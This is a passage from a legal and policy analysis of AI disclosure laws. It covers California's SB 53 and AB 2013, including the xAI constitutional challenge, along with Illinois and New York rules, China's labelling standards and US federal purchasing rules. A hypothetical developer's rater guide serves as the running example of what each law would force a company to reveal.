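The choice of law matters for training material that shapes a model's values because the Unfair Competition Law isn't limited to catastrophes. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing. A similar argument could apply to a company that advertised its chatbot as neutral but told its raters to favour one political party. That company would have no duty to publish its rater guide, but it could be sued for describing the chatbot falsely. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation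 from each defendant, so it would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match the maximum SB 53 penalty for a single violation.

A lawsuit can also bring out documents that no disclosure law covers, although OpenAI's case suggests that this can be slow. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Investigators who struggle to get a full account of security incidents might find it at least as hard to get a rater guide.

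Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups also used the Unfair Competition Law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. They could not have sought SB 53's penalties, because only the Attorney General can. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions". To prove this, the groups would need to establish what the companies intended, and specifications and rater guides would be obvious evidence.

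### Audits in Illinois, and the newer laws in New York and California

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state. Because it also concerns very large-scale harm, it gives the public no clear way to see Larkmoor's rule on political questions.

Illinois's SB 315 could reach further into a company's files because it requires annual audits from 2028, two years before the audits California removed from its own bill would have begun. To check Larkmoor's promise to train its chatbot to refuse weapons requests, an auditor with access to internal records could reasonably ask for the best evidence, which would be the guide's ten pages on weapons and a sample of the 30,000 comparisons that raters made using them. The guide's four pages on contested topics would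 be irrelevant. Readers of a published audit summary would mainly learn whether Larkmoor had kept its promise, and probably little about what it had told its raters.

California returned to outside checks with SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. SB 813 began as a plan for private bodies to certify AI companies' safety practices, and AB 1405 as a plan for a state register of AI auditors. A register affects who does the auditing but doesn't by itself entitle an auditor to see a rater guide. Certification could cover more training material if the certifying body made a specification part of its standard, but the company would show the specification to the certifier, who might have no reason to publish it.

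### Federal law

By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a frontier developer. The Office of Emergency Services may let companies report incidents under a federal rule instead if that rule is at least as strict, but this option doesn't cover frameworks or transparency reports.

*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the California Governor's Office, presented the law as filling a gap left by the federal government's failure to pass a comprehensive AI policy. About a year later, California Attorney General Bonta's office said he had opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In September 2026, he and attorneys general from both parties also urged Congress to regulate large AI models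 itself.

A federal statute that replaced state rules on catastrophic risk could remove Larkmoor's duty to publish a framework, along with any promises about refusal training that came with it. It would not change what the public knows about the chatbot's politics unless Congress added a disclosure duty that California left out. The lawsuit against OpenAI might survive such a statute, depending on how broadly Congress wrote it, because nuisance and unfair competition law apply to all kinds of businesses.

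## California's training-data law and the constitutional challenge to it

AB 2013, California's separate law on training data, took effect on the same day as SB 53. It covers generative AI, which includes systems that produce text, images, video or audio. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites before they make a system available to Californians, and again before each substantial modification. The requirement applies even if the system is free.

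The law applies to far more developers than SB 53 does. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out that it has no size threshold and no general exemption for models with public weights. It exempts only systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. A small open-source developer that is exempt from most of the EU's documentation duties would therefore have to publish a summary in California, and so would Larkmoor.

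### How far the summary reaches into post-training

The Act defines training to include "testing, validating, or fine tuning". Fine-tuning is a form of post-training, so the definition covers the stage at which Larkmoor uses its comparisons. AI companies would find this hard to dispute. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in its challenge to AB 2013, xAI itself describes reinforcement learning as a fine-tuning tool and says that developers label and curate data for this stage with "more direct human involvement".

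Larkmoor's comparisons train only the reward model and never the chatbot itself, but that is a weak reason to leave them out of the summary. The summary has to cover datasets "used in the development" of the system, and Larkmoor plainly used its comparisons to develop the chatbot. xAI complains that the Act refers to training in one place and development in another, and no court has yet decided whether "development" is broader than "training".

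Six of the twelve topics in the summary could reveal something about a chatbot's values. The other six concern copyright, purchases, personal and consumer information, and dates.

| Topic | A thin answer from Larkmoor | A full answer from Larkmoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources or owners | "Websites, data vendors, users and contractors" | The names of the data firm and of the university behind the public preference set |
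| How the datasets further the system's purpose | "They make the assistant more useful" | "The comparisons teach the assistant to be accurate, safe and neutral on contested political questions" |
| Number of data points | "More than 10 trillion tokens" | "About 700,000 comparisons, besides the text" |
| Types of labels | "Preference labels" | "Which of two answers is better, and whether either takes a political side" |
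| Cleaning or modification, and its purpose | "We removed poor data to improve quality" | "We removed the work of raters who kept preferring partisan answers" |
| Use of synthetic data | "Yes" | "Yes, including 100,000 comparisons by an AI judge that followed our specification" |

What a company must disclose under the topic on labels can depend on how it collects its ratings. An ordinary preference record has one label, which marks the answer the rater chose. Larkmoor would describe that label in the same words as the other version of the company, which prefers answers that take a position. If Larkmoor's raters also ticked a box whenever an answer took a political side, the tick would be a second type of label. Larkmoor would have to describe it, and the public would learn that the company checks its chatbot's answers for political slant. If the raters applied the same rule without ticking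 a box, Larkmoor would have no second label to report.

The topic on cleaning also goes further than the EU's public Summary, which leaves out most data selection. If Larkmoor discards the work of partisan raters, it has modified a dataset, and the Act requires it to state the "intended purpose". An honest answer would reveal part of the rule on contested political questions. Larkmoor could try to cover every kind of cleaning with one sentence about quality, but that would describe the purpose of this step poorly.

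AI feedback less clearly counts as synthetic data. The Act defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. An AI judge's verdict on two answers doesn't obviously resemble any seed data, so Larkmoor might leave it out of its disclosure about synthetic data. It would still have to account for the verdicts as labels in a dataset, and arguably name the judge as their source.

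Whether Larkmoor can give the thin answers depends on what "high-level summary" means. According to the law firm ECJ, legislators adopted that phrase in place of a stricter "description of each dataset". ECJ reads the change as recognition that a company's choice of datasets may itself be proprietary, but it also thinks a single summary of all the datasets together is arguably contrary to the Act's text and purpose. A single summary would let Larkmoor lump its 700,000 comparisons in with trillions of tokens of text, whereas summarizing each main kind of data separately would mean reporting the comparisons' own size, labels and purpose.

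Suppose Larkmoor reverses its political rule in June and retrains the chatbot on 20,000 new comparisons. A modification, including fine-tuning, is substantial if it "materially changes" how the system functions or performs. Retraining the chatbot to give its opinion on immigration probably meets that test, so Larkmoor would need a new summary before releasing the retrained chatbot. The new collection dates would show that the company had gathered more data in June, but readers would learn why only if Larkmoor explained the purpose of the comparisons in more than general terms.

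The law mostly doesn't cover the rater guide and the specification, because they aren't datasets. Developers must post "documentation regarding the data", including but not limited to the summary, and a campaigner could argue that this covers a guide on how to produce the data. But the legislature replaced a description of each dataset with a high-level summary, so it is unlikely to have meant to require 120 pages of instructions. As in the EU, the law would cover the specification if Larkmoor trained the chatbot on its text, but a line about "internal documents" would probably be enough to comply.

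AB 2013 therefore reaches preference data much more directly than SB 53, and because it is not limited to catastrophic risks, it does not exclude political matters. Its weakness is enforcement, since it contains no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that an Assembly committee analysis identified the Unfair Competition Law, which California has since used against OpenAI, as a likely way to enforce the Act, and that the state's Justice Department requested money to monitor compliance.

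### xAI's three claims

xAI sued Attorney General Bonta three days before the law took effect. It also posted a short disclosure as a precaution. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In January 2026 the company asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it until the case was over.

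xAI claims, among other things, that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. xAI says that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It gives the example of a company that assembles legal briefs to train a legal model, and argues that rivals could collect their own once they knew about the briefs.

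xAI argues this claim in two ways. The value of a secret lies in keeping others out, so a law that forces publication takes the whole of it at once. Alternatively, a court can weigh the owner's reasonable expectations, its economic loss and the character of the government's action. xAI began building models in early 2023, almost a year before legislators introduced AB 2013, and expected existing trade-secret law to protect its work. It also objects that the law reaches back to systems released since January 2022 and has no procedure for marking information as confidential.

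xAI also claims that the law is too vague to obey. The Act doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it can't tell whether a high-level summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". Companies must also describe how their datasets further a system's intended purpose. xAI asks whether a company must reveal its internal strategy for valuing each dataset or can just state that the data make the model more effective. The answer matters for Larkmoor because only the first kind of description would include its rule on political questions.

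xAI's remaining claim, under the First Amendment, has attracted the most attention. The amendment protects a right not to speak, which extends to facts a company would rather not disclose. xAI argues that AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech, that the exemptions for security, aviation and defence favour some viewpoints over others, and that California wants to influence what Grok says by exposing its training data.

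### How courts test a law that compels speech

The result of a speech claim depends heavily on which test the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, distinguish three tests, two of them named after Supreme Court cases.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate what someone says, unless the speech is commercial | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
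| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an unjustified or undue burden |

Courts rarely uphold laws under strict scrutiny, but they uphold most disclosure laws under the more lenient *Zauderer* test. Commercial speech originally meant advertising and other offers to do business. Courts have extended the category to some information that companies must disclose about their products, but they disagree about how far it goes. They also disagree about when the *Zauderer* test applies to a required disclosure, and some judges would limit it to laws against misleading advertising.

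Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court for central California, refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that he treated AB 2013 as a law that makes companies speak to the public rather than report to the government. Such a law faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Bernal concluded that the speech was probably commercial because the summaries help people decide which AI model to use.

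Bernal addressed political values directly, according to the excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI had quoted a passage about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" as evidence that California wanted to shape the opinions of xAI's models. Bernal replied that the words came from a union federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the Act regulates or censors a model because of its data. He accepted that some people might choose or avoid a model because of political bias they perceived in its datasets, and wrote that consumers are entitled to consider this.

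Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he still applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data, but he couldn't yet tell whether California had required more than it needed. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, which fell short of the likelihood required for an injunction.

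On vagueness, Bernal noted that a precise list of topics follows the words "high-level summary", and that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense* reports that he also rejected the trade-secret argument. xAI had written mostly about the industry in general, and Bernal criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company with a specific document to protect, such as a rater guide, could avoid that criticism by asking to show it to the judge in confidence.

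### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that telling consumers facts about a product is "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. That fits the stated aim of the bill's author, Jacqui Irwin. Perkins Coie's *AB 2013 New California AI Law Mandates Disclosure GenAI Training Data* quotes her as wanting consumers to be able to "compare competing systems and services".

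Two groups of outsiders filed briefs supporting California on 22 July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summary to an ingredient label and asked the court to apply *Zauderer*. It defended the law partly by arguing that it requires little, since developers must describe only the kinds of data they used and where the data came from, and don't have to disclose their datasets, algorithms or source code. This argument helps AB 2013, but it would be awkward for anyone defending a law that required disclosure of the full text of a rater guide.

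The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, argues in its *xAI v. Bonta* brief (2026) that transparency laws help people make decisions "as both consumers and citizens", and that courts should be relatively lenient with laws that spread accurate information about products. Commercial-speech doctrine is built around buyers, but someone who wants to know how a chatbot handles immigration may be asking mainly as a citizen.

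On 9 November, nine days before the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal, the same court decided a case about California's climate disclosure laws, *U.S. Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes how the judges divided the duties:

- Companies must report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court treated this as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and left the duty in force.
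- Companies would also have had to report emissions by suppliers and customers. The court applied strict scrutiny, because these reports concern the conduct of independent third parties, and blocked the duty for now.
- A separate law required companies to assess their climate-related financial risks and identify what they were doing about them. The court applied strict scrutiny here too, because companies would have to make predictive and normative judgments, and blocked the whole law for now.

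The decision helps California defend AB 2013, since the size and source of a dataset are facts about a company's own operations. It may make SB 53 harder to defend, because a frontier AI framework and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments closely resemble the climate-risk reports that the court blocked. California could answer that SB 53 concerns dangers from the product itself, which matter more directly to its users than a company's exposure to climate risk does.

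*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges who heard xAI's appeal on 18 November appeared sceptical of the company's case and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, given that the list of topics is open-ended. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 stays in force in the meantime, and Bernal has paused the case in his court. A win for California would settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

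### The precedent on content moderation

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which another of Elon Musk's companies won, is the closest precedent for a law on rater guidelines. California had required social media companies to submit reports on their terms of service and on how they moderate users' posts, using categories chosen by the state. A district court upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech and blocked the law under strict scrutiny.

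Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the judges objected to making companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", such as hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalization. A company that had no policy on "radicalization", or that rejected the term, would still have had to explain its position under that heading. The judges also suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. They did not have to decide that point, so it does not bind later courts.

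X's moderators follow rules on which posts to remove, much as Larkmoor's raters follow rules on which answers to reward. Both sets of rules are likely to cover hate speech and misinformation, and both companies would rather not argue about them in public. But moderation rules apply to what users write, whereas a rater guide shapes the company's own product. That makes the guide look more like a product specification, which helps the state. However, a company could also argue that its chatbot's answers are its own speech, and that it decides what to say by writing the guide.

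### Whether a state could make Larkmoor publish its rater guide

If California amended AB 2013 to require developers to post their rater guidelines in full, it would argue that the guidelines are factual business documents. It is a fact that Larkmoor told its raters to prefer neutral answers on immigration, even if people disagree about immigration itself. Larkmoor would not have to adopt the state's categories or write anything new, so the law would avoid the main defect the judges found in *X Corp.* and come close to the kind of disclosure they thought acceptable. And if consumers may choose a model partly by its political bias, as Bernal accepted, they would learn much more from the guidelines than from a list of datasets.

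Larkmoor would reply that the guide is 120 pages of opinion rather than fact. Publishing it would announce that the company considers abortion a contested question and the human cause of climate change a settled one. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices in crisis pregnancy centres, the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Other courts have struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk. Larkmoor could add that its terms of service are part of its contract with customers, whereas the guide is an internal document that no customer has seen.

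California has the better argument on whether publication would force Larkmoor to form an opinion. In the climate case, the court objected to making companies reach predictive and normative judgments. Larkmoor reached its judgments when it wrote the guide, and the law would only reveal them. A law that instead told Larkmoor to explain its position on immigration, abortion and gun control would probably fail under *X Corp.*

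Larkmoor has the better argument on *Zauderer*, because a court would struggle to call the four pages on contested topics uncontroversial. California's realistic hope is therefore intermediate scrutiny, which would apply only if the court accepts that the guide is commercial speech. If it doesn't, strict scrutiny would apply and the state would very likely lose. In their strict scrutiny analysis, the climate judges pointed to voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive alternative, and some AI companies already publish their specifications voluntarily.

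Under intermediate scrutiny, the state could not require more disclosure than it needs. If its aim was to inform people about political slant, requiring all 120 pages would be too much, since most of them deal with tone, accuracy and safety. Requiring only the four pages on politics would single out politically fraught topics for disclosure, much as the state did in *X Corp.* The state could avoid both problems by requiring a summary of the guide's main instructions, with each company choosing its own headings, but Larkmoor could then write only "be accurate, helpful and balanced".

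The state's reasons for a law on rater guidelines would also attract more suspicion. xAI's claim that California wanted to influence its models' opinions failed partly because AB 2013 covers datasets in general and most of its topics have nothing to do with politics. Legislators would pass a law on rater guidelines because the guidelines shape a model's values. If one of them said in debate that publication would embarrass companies into making their chatbots less left-wing or less right-wing, Larkmoor's lawyers would quote the remark in their complaint as evidence of the state's motive.

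### Trade secrets and a narrower law

The property claim would also be stronger for a rater guide than for a summary of datasets. Larkmoor spent money on the guide, limits who can read it, and would lose the secret completely once the guide was online. A rival could copy the pages on weapons or medical advice within a day. But Larkmoor would struggle to show that the list of contested topics has much commercial value, because a competitor could draw up its own in an afternoon. A state could reduce the risk by letting companies redact instructions with competitive value, as SB 53 does, and by covering only guides written after the law passed. Companies could then no longer say that they wrote the guides expecting them to stay secret.

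Sending the guide to a regulator in confidence would protect most of its value as a secret. It might also strengthen the state's free-speech defense, because Bernal distinguished speaking to the public from reporting to the government. But the public would see no more of the guide than it sees of the documents companies give the EU's AI Office.

A state would be more likely to win if its law applied only to companies that advertise their chatbots as politically neutral, and required them to publish the instructions on neutrality that they gave their raters. Even judges who would limit *Zauderer* to misleading advertising might accept such a law, though they would still have to decide whether the instructions were uncontroversial. But Larkmoor could avoid the duty by removing the word "neutral" from its website.

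The same constitutional limits would apply to Congress. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, that would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the most influential models, including rules on how developers train them. Rules on how models are trained could cover rater guidelines, which the word "datasets" in AB 2013 does not. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts and avoid making them judge contested issues in the government's terms. Requiring a company to disclose what it told its raters would follow that advice better than requiring it to say whether its model is biased.

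## Rules that name specifications or labelling instructions: China and US federal purchasing

California's training-data law covers Larkmoor's comparisons but probably not the guide its raters followed. China's rules explicitly cover such guides. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to write labelling rules and explain them to the authorities on request. The US federal government has sought related material through its purchasing. Under an executive order of July 2025, companies that sell it language models can be open about any ideological judgements in the models by disclosing their specifications. Both governments have also said which values they accept, so officials can check a company's disclosures against an official standard.

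### What Chinese regulators can ask for

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) require a provider that labels data during development to write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, train its labellers and check samples of their work (Article 8). A provider must also explain its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work when the authorities require this in an inspection (Article 19). Officials must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential. The Measures do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public.

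Suppose Larkmoor set up a subsidiary to offer its chatbot in China. It would have to explain its labelling guide, including the four pages on contested political topics, because an inspector can't tell whether labelling rules are clear and workable without knowing what they say. In the EU, by contrast, Larkmoor could mention "written guidelines" in one sentence and argue that officials didn't need the guide itself to check its compliance with the AI Act.

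The Measures don't define labelling, but a national standard in force since November 2025 does. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) separately defines preference data, and that definition covers labellers scoring or ranking different answers to the same prompt, as Larkmoor's raters do.

The standard's general definition of labelling also includes automated methods, and its broad definition of labelling rules covers the methods and requirements that labelling follows. The prompt Larkmoor gives its AI judge, including the specification passages in it, therefore arguably counts as a labelling rule, although the definition of preference data mentions only human labellers. The Measures don't mention specifications, so Larkmoor could probably withhold the rest of the 60-page specification unless an inspector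 treated it as part of how the company's algorithms work.

### Registration before launch

Companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a safety assessment and register with the authorities. A general chatbot that discusses politics is almost certainly such a service. The Guangzhou city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide to registering algorithms and models, lists labelling rules among the key documents a company submits, along with its safety assessment, blocked keywords and test questions. The guide describes one city's procedure, but the files go on to the national regulator, so companies elsewhere probably submit similar documents.

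Larkmoor would also supply two kinds of test account, one with its additional content filters and one without. Officials could compare them to see which refusals came from the filters and which from the model itself. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and tests the model, and then the national regulator does its own review. If the provincial regulator rejects an application, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model based on the feedback and applies again.

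The public sees much less. The authorities publish a list of approved models with their registration numbers. Under a separate procedure for algorithms, companies publish an account of each algorithm's basic principles, operation, uses and purpose. Neither publication has to include labelling rules.

The Measures set no fines, but regulators can impose penalties under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data protection. If those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The registration requirement probably matters more to a company than any of these, because it gives officials a say before the chatbot has any users.

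### The values China's rules impose

Larkmoor's labelling rules would have to comply with the rest of the Measures, including Article 4, which requires services to uphold "core socialist values". Article 4 bans content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the national image or undermines national unity. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other characteristics.

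A second standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), turns these principles into a list of 31 risks. Eight concern socialist core values and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, individual rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Assessors check that a company's safety labelling rules address the main risks. Covering all 31 is an optional item in the assessment.

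Larkmoor would find it difficult to keep its rule on contested questions unchanged, because a balanced answer on Taiwanese independence could count as inciting separatism. It would probably take Taiwan off its list of contested topics and tell raters to prefer answers that follow the government's position.

Under the safety standard, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or harmful content, and it must answer all others. Companies prepare at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The company therefore couldn't solve the problem by training the chatbot to avoid Chinese politics altogether. The chatbot has to discuss these subjects, and the list of risks limits what it can say about them.

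The annotation standard also recommends that safety labels make up at least 3% of all labelled data, with at least 200 for each risk. For Larkmoor's 500,000 comparisons, that means at least 15,000 safety comparisons, of which 6,200 would be enough to cover the 31 risks at 200 each. Larkmoor already has 30,000 comparisons on refusing help with weapons, twice the recommended minimum, but they would leave most of the 31 risks uncovered.

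The standard includes sample preference pairs. In one, the question is how to download pirated software. The better answer refuses and cites Chinese copyright law, while the worse one offers download addresses. In another, the question is how to build a perpetual motion machine, and the better answer explains why one is physically impossible. The state has therefore published examples of the preferences it wants models to learn, though none deals with a contested political question. The standard also treats a distinctive personal style as a defect unless the task calls for one.

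Both standards are recommended rather than compulsory, but the safety standard is meant to support registration, so a company that ignored it would risk having its application rejected. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in the introduction to its translation of the safety standard that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

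### The arguments over China's rules

The case for these rules begins with the annotation standard's introduction, which states that labelling directly determines the quality and safety of training data and of a model's output, and that unclear rules and poor management of labellers can create new risks. InstructGPT's tendency to hedge gives this some support. OpenAI's researchers suspected that an instruction to raters was a cause, and a list of datasets would not have shown that instruction.

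Defenders can also point out that many of the 31 risks worry governments outside China. CSET says that several risks in an earlier version of the safety standard, including algorithmic bias and disclosure of personal information, are widely recognised internationally. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft both 2025 standards, and DeepSeek helped draft the one on safety, so the requirements are presumably workable for large companies.

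The main criticism is that "safety" includes the government's political interests. CSET writes that the definition in a draft of the annotation standard extends to "censorship of content that criticizes Communist Party rule". An inspection could remove a discriminatory instruction from a rater guide, but it could also remove one that allowed criticism of the government. Chinese users would see neither change, because only the company and the regulator see the guide.

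### What the US order lets vendors disclose

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that developers have built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

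The exception lets a developer disclose an ideological judgement instead of staying neutral. Larkmoor treats the human cause of climate change as settled, and an official who disagreed might call that an ideological judgement. Larkmoor could reply that truth-seeking requires it to follow the science, or it could show users its list of contested topics. The other version of Larkmoor, which trains its chatbot to take positions on immigration, would need the exception more. It might argue that a user who asks whether to cut immigration has prompted the opinion.

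The order directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the model's "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes this disclosure as something vendors "must" do, but the order's text makes it optional. The order also directs the budget office to avoid requiring model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

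It's unclear who would have to see the specification. The exception covers judgements that are readily accessible to the end user, so giving the document only to a purchasing officer might not be enough. If an agency used Larkmoor's chatbot on a public website, the end users would be citizens, and Larkmoor might have to publish its list of topics. But the order doesn't explicitly require a vendor who discloses its specification to do so publicly, and it gives private citizens no right to enforce it.

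### What the budget office's memorandum asks for

The Office of Management and Budget issued the implementing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), in December 2025. It divides the information agencies seek into two levels and does not mention specifications, rater guidelines or preference data. It also leaves out the order's reference to DEI.

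At the minimum level, agencies must request an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources such as user guides; and a way for users to report biased answers. Only the card is likely to deal with training. For that card, Larkmoor could reuse the 66-word account of its comparisons that it wrote for the EU.

An agency that wants more assurance may request further information, such as:

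- steps in training or post-training that affect how factual the model's answers are
- system prompts, especially instructions for when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
- the kinds of output that filters block
- the results and methods of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
- changes made to comply with another government's rules

Larkmoor trained the model to follow its rule on contested questions, so the system prompt doesn't have to repeat the rule, and an agency that asked only for the prompt might learn nothing about it. A tester could learn more by asking for the best case for cutting immigration and the best case for raising it, then comparing the answers. That would measure how balanced the chatbot was but wouldn't reveal what Larkmoor had told its raters. The items on the memorandum's list are only examples, so an agency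 could also ask for the guide's pages on neutrality as a relevant part of post-training.

Under the last item on the list, if Larkmoor sold the US government a model that it had retrained to meet China's standards, an agency could ask what it had changed.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and they must write the principles into new contracts. They should also make the disclosure requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to terminate a contract if the vendor won't correct a violation. The order makes the vendor pay for taking the model out of service after such a termination. National security systems are exempt, as are models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences, although the memorandum encourages some checks on both. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

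Hickok (2026) argues that the memorandum is too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. Agencies that buy through resellers may have particular trouble getting answers. The budget office acknowledges that what these agencies learn depends on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate.

### How the main purchasing agency applied the order in 2026

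The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, spent much of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. Its March draft would have required vendors to disclose information about how they trained their models, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026). Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) adds that the draft would have let GSA run automated tests for bias and suspend models that did not comply.

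GSA then softened the clause in stages. In June it exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and gave contractors a chance to fix problems before termination (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). In August, Will (2026) reported that technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to parts of the clause, including the unbiased AI principles (*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

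According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause, issued on 28 September and mandatory from 19 October, replaces the principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. It applies only where a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the ban on partisan or ideological judgements was also removed. But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

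FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* explains that vendors must still provide documentation and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles. Larkmoor might have to guess which documents a request covered. It could send a summary of its bias tests and wait to see whether GSA asked for the instructions to its raters.

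### The arguments over the federal rules

The order's defenders say that ideology can make a model inaccurate. The order cites an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders because its developer had trained it to prioritise diversity over accuracy. It states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but shouldn't buy ones that sacrifice truth to an ideological agenda. The distinction between regulating and buying is reasonable, and a buyer who cares about neutrality has good reason to ask how the seller tried to achieve it. Vendors also keep a good deal of freedom, since they can choose which documents to offer.

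Critics object that officials decide what counts as ideology. The order itself is not neutral on contested questions, because its description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". If Larkmoor listed systemic racism as a contested topic and had its chatbot present both sides, an official could accuse Larkmoor of presenting ideology as neutrality. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and that people would understand it differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the final clause as much less harmful than the drafts, but warned that an administration with a political agenda could interpret even the duty of accuracy broadly.

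### When disclosure becomes control

China's rules give officials more of the material and more power over it than the federal rules do.

| Question | China | US federal purchasing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which material? | Labelling rules and training data; specifications probably only where they guide labelling | Specifications as an option under the order; system prompts and post-training steps if an agency asks |
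| Who receives it? | Provincial and national regulators | The agency buying the model |
| In what detail? | The labelling rules themselves, at registration | A summary, unless the agency asks for more |
| With what force? | Refusal of registration or suspension of the service | Loss of the contract, and some of the costs of replacing the model |

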